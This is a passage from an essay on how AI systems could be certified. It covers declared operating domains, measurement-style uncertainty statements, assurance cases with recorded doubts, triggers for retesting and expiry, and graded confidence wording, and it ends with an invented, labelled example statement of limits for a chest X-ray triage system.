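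Two fatal crashes in Florida show why the required response matters. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry that was crossing the highway. Tesla's manual said the steering function was for highways without cross traffic, but the car let the driver use it elsewhere. American crash investigators recommended that manufacturers build in safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing lorry in much the same way. The crashes are good evidence that a sentence in a manual is a weak safeguard, though they don't prove that an enforced limit would have saved both drivers.

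The main objection to declared domains is that disclaimers can shift blame to users. If an X-ray company writes "not for children" in its instructions and a busy hospital sends a child's scan through anyway, the company can say that the hospital misused the product.

A standard can make this harder by requiring the provider to enforce an exclusion in software wherever the software can detect the excluded case. X-ray files normally include the patient's date of birth, so the system could leave a child's scan unranked and mark it for a radiologist. The AI Act requires providers to deal with reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a child's scan in a general hospital is easy to foresee. ISO 14971 ranks safety information for users below safe design and protective measures. Users still have to do much of the checking for exclusions that software can't detect, such as a type of implant that hardly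 shows on the image.

Dividing the domain into parts also lets a regulator withdraw permission for only some of them. California could bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026 and still allow its cars on city streets, because freeways and city streets are easy to tell apart.

#### Systems without a natural domain

People use general-purpose systems for nearly anything, so a list of intended uses would be either endless or too vague to check. The best solution is to declare what has been tested instead of what the system is for. A guide to evaluation practice from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, similarly states what it doesn't cover. It excludes adversarial testing and evaluations of AI agents, and names other documents that cover agents in more depth. It also excludes the interpretation of results, which is unfortunate for buyers, who mostly want to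 know what a score means for them.

A company that builds a pharmacy assistant on a general model can declare a much narrower domain than the model's maker can. The maker could still declare limits on actions, for example that the evidence covers only agents without access to payments or the open internet. Much of what people do with a general model will still fall outside the tested domain, so a standard can't require the system to stop every time that happens. Users of a general model would mostly learn from the declaration how little the tests covered.

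### A measurement statement

Laboratories already have an agreed way to report what they know about a measurement. JCGM (2008), a joint committee of international measurement and standards organisations, publishes the guide they follow. A laboratory first combines all the sources of error it knows about into one standard uncertainty, u, and then multiplies this by a factor k to get a wider margin:

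U = k × u

In the guide's example, a laboratory weighs a nominal 100 g mass. It finds a combined standard uncertainty (u) of 0.35 mg and multiplies it by a coverage factor (k) of 2.26 to get an expanded uncertainty (U) of 0.79 mg. It reports 100.02147 g ± 0.00079 g, along with the value of k, the 95% level of confidence and how it arrived at that level. It also has to define exactly what it measured and document each source of uncertainty in enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation or update it with new data.

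Two of the guide's cautions apply directly to AI. First, the stated level of confidence is itself rather uncertain, especially near 100%, because nobody knows the extreme ends of the distribution well. Second, a statement of uncertainty is different from a safety limit. If a system misses between 2% and 4% of urgent scans, someone still has to decide whether 4% is tolerable.

#### Results that aren't quantities

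The guide covers quantities such as mass, but a classifier outputs a category, such as "collapsed lung", which can't be given a plus-or-minus range. In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) point out that neither the guide nor the international vocabulary of measurement explains how to evaluate uncertainty for categories with no natural order. They propose that a classifier give a probability for each possible category, and that users summarise how spread out those probabilities are.

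They identify five sources of uncertainty. For the X-ray system, these are:

- errors in the training images and their labels
- images that fit more than one finding, whatever the model
- the choice of one type of model over another
- the particular internal numbers that training produced
- noise in the new image

A company can't always separate the five sources of uncertainty. In a case study on detecting an irregular heartbeat with the light sensors in wearable devices, Bilson and colleagues used a method that captures uncertainty from both the data and the model but doesn't model each of the five sources separately. All five concern the choice among listed findings, so they don't cover a finding that nobody listed.

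This problem affects statements about a single scan more than statements about the whole system. The share of urgent scans that a system misses is an ordinary number, so a provider can report it much as a laboratory reports a mass. A useful statement would define a miss, give the number of cases and misses, explain how the provider chose the cases and who decided the right answers, and give the estimate with an interval and its confidence level. It would also name the software version and the test date.

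#### What the number refers to

The statement also has to specify whether the figure refers to a fixed set of test questions or to all similar questions. Keller and colleagues analysed 22 language models and found that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not across all similar questions. An average can also hide how consistently a model answers the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logic, but their answers to any one question were more consistent on the tables.

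In comments on NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests, Princeton University researchers called accuracy necessary but insufficient. They had evaluated 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, using twelve measures of reliability. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, and claims that stay within the benchmark's intended scope. Providers do not have to follow these recommendations.

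Even a correctly calculated interval usually covers only sampling error. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that benchmarks and audits often have other weaknesses. They may measure test-taking skill, generalise poorly to real use, or fail to capture an abstract concept such as deception. Better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins, so companies have a commercial reason to want it.

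Experience in physics suggests that such statements of uncertainty help but tend to be overconfident. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of constants such as the speed of light with later, better values. Physicists had repeatedly understated their uncertainty, mainly because they had missed sources of error. Henrion and Fischhoff could discover this only because the physicists had published their margins of error. If an AI provider publishes only "97% accurate", nobody can check in the same way whether it has understated its uncertainty.

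#### The proposed document on uncertainty in AI

A more specific text is slowly being developed. IEC's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* is a proposal to define terms, describe the main methods and set requirements for using them throughout a system's life. According to the proposal, training data often can't represent the whole intended domain, so systems will encounter situations that their development covered poorly. Good uncertainty estimates could help a monitor detect these situations while the system is running. Existing standards, including the robustness series, don't cover uncertainty quantification in detail.

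ISO/IEC registered the project as a future Technical Specification, TS 25223, on 6 August 2024 and doesn't seem to have recorded any later stage. The ISO/IEC joint group on functional safety and AI is responsible for it. Since October 2026, projects have had to reach approval within 36 months or be cancelled automatically, and only International Standards and their amendments can get an extension, according to ISO (2026). If the 36 months started at registration and the rule covers projects already under way, the group has until August 2027. A companion draft, ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems*, would describe reliability metrics and a statistical procedure for assessing them.

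### An assurance case that records its own doubts

An assurance case is an argument, so people can write doubts into it, such as "the radiologists who labelled the test scans may have seen the system's flags". Doubts like this are hard to express in a measurement statement.

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) introduces a method that keeps the usual assurance case structure of claims, evidence and arguments and adds "defeaters", which are recorded reasons to doubt some part of the case. Ordinary assurance cases had served traditional safety-critical systems well, but the paper reports that they were "floundering" with autonomous systems based on machine learning.

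*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. If the X-ray company claims to miss fewer than 4% of urgent scans, an audit at one hospital that found it missed 10% would be a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for the claim. The worry about radiologists who saw the flags is an undercutting defeater, because the claim could still be true.

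The team first builds the positive case, then looks for defeaters and tries to resolve each one, through new evidence or a change to the claim. Some doubts will remain, and *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that someone has to accept these before the case is complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists the three categories of remaining doubt that Bloomfield and Rushby identified:

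- doubts about whether the argument is logically coherent
- doubts about the quality or quantity of the evidence
- doubts about steps that are logically valid but don't hold in the actual setting

The paper suggests adding a category for circumstances outside the developer's control, such as a hospital cutting its night staff. Monitoring the system in use can help with doubts about such circumstances, for example through indicators like those in UL 4600.

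#### Confirmation bias

The people who write an assurance case usually want the product to pass, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. The standard example is the safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had failed to deal with the fire hazard. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

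Assurance 2.0 makes the search for objections part of the work. As *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains, it tries to reduce confirmation bias through counterclaims and whole counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe. This is promising, but a team can write weak objections and then rebut them. A standard could therefore require the counter-case to be written by someone outside the development team who gains nothing if the system passes.

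The Nimrod case also shows that recording doubts isn't enough. About 40% of its hazards were still marked "open" and about 30% "unclassified", but the contractor did not make this clear to its customer. A standard should require the case to list open doubts at the front, with the name of whoever accepted each one and why.

#### Turning doubts into a score

Some engineers express confidence in an assurance case by counting the doubts they have resolved. If a team has raised 20 doubts and resolved 18, it writes 18|20. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* notes that the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. The team could add ten trivial doubts, resolve them all and report 28|30, which looks better even though two serious doubts are still unresolved.

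*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic" and expects that many situations will need a judgement in words instead. An inspector could still verify that the log exists, that an outsider contributed to it and that someone is responsible for every open doubt. There is little evidence that such process requirements make products safer. A more certain benefit is that a regulator or a court can later see what the company knew.

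### Triggers for retesting, withdrawal and expiry

Evidence about a system goes out of date, so claims based on it need a way to lapse. Standards themselves have a similar mechanism. In May 2027, ISO and IEC will replace their systematic reviews of standards with "stability dates", which show how long readers can expect a text to stay unchanged. The committee chooses the date, within five years for a first edition, and can bring it forward. After that, it can confirm the text repeatedly, for up to 12 years each time. A test method for language models would be obsolete long before 12 years had passed.

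Certificates for products also expire. Under the AI Act, a certificate from an outside assessor lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the listed uses. These limits are too long to be much use alone, because a product updated as often as GPT-4o would go through about 20 versions in four years. The Act therefore also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

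A standard could name more specific events that suspend a claim. For the X-ray system, these might include retraining, a new make of scanner, or too many confirmed misses. The limit on misses needs a number. Suppose the system missed 3% of urgent scans in its test, and the hospital follows up every patient and counts the misses in each batch of 300 urgent scans. The hospital should expect about 9 misses per batch. If the rule suspends the claim at 15, each batch has about a 4% chance of causing a false alarm. If the miss rate doubles, a single batch has about an 80% chance of triggering the suspension.

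If 2% of scans are urgent and the hospital takes 150 chest X-rays a day, a batch takes 100 days. Pooling scans from ten similar hospitals would cut that to ten days, but it could hide a problem at one of them, so each hospital should also keep its own count.

AISI got very different results for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, which is a strong reason to retest each new version. There is much less evidence on whether formal triggers reduce accidents.

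#### Whether constant revision makes certification useless

A certificate that lapses with every update may be worth little to a buyer, and assessors couldn't keep up with the work. It could also make products less safe, because a company would have a reason to delay a security fix that voids its certificate.

Most of this objection disappears if a standard keeps the method stable and lets only the results expire. The committee could leave the sampling rules and the definition of a miss unchanged for years, while the company retests each version on hidden cases that an independent laboratory holds. Under the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. The FDA likewise lets medical device makers agree on a plan for changes in advance. For urgent security fixes, a standard could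 allow release first and require the retest within a few days.

These remedies suit an image classifier better than a chatbot. The X-ray company can describe in advance how it will retrain on new scans and what result would stop the release. The maker of a general model often can't predict which abilities an update will change, so it has less useful information to put in such a plan.

### Graded words for confidence

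Some of the important judgements don't come from any test, such as whether next year's patients will resemble this year's. Scientific bodies that advise governments have the same problem and use words with fixed meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) both attach ranges of probability to their terms, though the ranges differ:

| Term | IPCC | EFSA |
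|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–10% |

The IPCC rates confidence separately from probability, on a scale from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well experts agree. This is useful because a probability can rest on a lot of evidence or very little. EFSA asks its assessors to put numbers on as many uncertainties as they can and to describe the rest.

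Readers often misunderstand verbal probability terms such as "very likely". In a study published in 2014 by David Budescu and colleagues, samples of the public from 24 countries, in 17 languages, read sentences from IPCC reports. They interpreted the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought readers' interpretations closer to the IPCC's in every sample.

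Phrases that convey similar probabilities can also lead people to different decisions. In 1999 Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun asked people whether a friend should try a migraine treatment. About nine in ten recommended it when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only about a third did when this was "quite uncertain", although people gave the two phrases similar probabilities. A provider could therefore choose phrases that encourage a favourable reading.

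In a series of experiments in 2020, one of them on the BBC News website, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range lowered people's trust in a figure only slightly, while saying more vaguely, in words, that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. The finding is relevant to companies, which may fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less.

All of this supports printing numbers with the words, and numbers alone where a test has produced them. The ISO and IEC rule that requirements must be verifiable also limits the use of graded words. "The provider shall have high confidence" would break the rule, because two inspectors could disagree about whether it had been met. A committee could meet the rule by defining the term, for example by reserving "high confidence" for results that two independent laboratories have obtained on separate samples.

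### An example for the X-ray system

The statement below combines most of these devices on one page. *It is an illustration: the product, the hospitals and all the figures are invented.*

| Statement of limits: chest X-ray triage system, version 3.2, tested March 2026 | |
|---|---|
| **Measured** | The system missed 36 of 1,200 urgent scans (3.0%). At 95% confidence, the miss rate is below 4%. |
| | With portable scanners, it missed 9 of 150 urgent scans (6%). At 95% confidence, the rate is below 11%. |
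| | It wrongly flagged 2,940 of 58,800 non-urgent scans (5%). |
| | Sample: all 60,000 adult patients without chest implants or earlier lung surgery who had a frontal chest X-ray on a scanner of make A or B at four hospitals in 2025, one scan each. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the system's output, and a third settled disagreements. |
| **Assumed** | The radiologists' readings are correct. |
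| | Patients at the buyer's hospital resemble those at the four test hospitals. Confidence: medium, because all four are large city hospitals in one country. |
| | A radiologist reads every unflagged scan within four hours. |
| **Not tested** | Patients under 18, patients with chest implants or earlier lung surgery, side views, and other makes of scanner. |
| | Whether radiologists read unflagged scans less carefully after months of use. |
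| | Any condition not listed under "Measured". |
| **Response outside the tested conditions** | The software doesn't rank scans of patients under 18, side views or scans from other makes of scanner. It sends them to a radiologist. Staff have to pick out patients with implants or earlier lung surgery. |
| **What voids the claim** | Any retraining or change of the flagging threshold, until the new version passes the same test on new scans. |
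| | New image-processing software on the scanners, until the hospital has repeated the test on its own scans. |
| | 15 or more confirmed misses in a batch of 300 urgent scans. |
| | The date 31 March 2027. |
| **Open doubts accepted** | The effect on radiologists' attention. Accepted by the company's medical director, who will review it after six months of use. |

An assessor could check nearly every line of the statement against the company's records. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide whether 4% is acceptable, and can use the statement's miss rate for portable scanners in doing so. That rate is twice the overall figure and matters a great deal to an emergency department that uses almost nothing but portable scanners.

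The assumptions are the weakest lines. The hospital can verify the four-hour limit with a timer, but it can't easily tell whether its patients resemble those in the test. To check, it could run the system on a year of its own past scans before relying on it, as hospitals could have done with Epic's sepsis model.

The line that excludes every unlisted condition covers failures nobody has thought of, but it doesn't prevent them. If a new kind of implant hides collapsed lungs, the company has made no promise about scans that show the implant, but the hospital will keep sending them through the system until someone notices the misses. Patients are therefore protected mainly by the four-hour reading limit and the count of confirmed misses.
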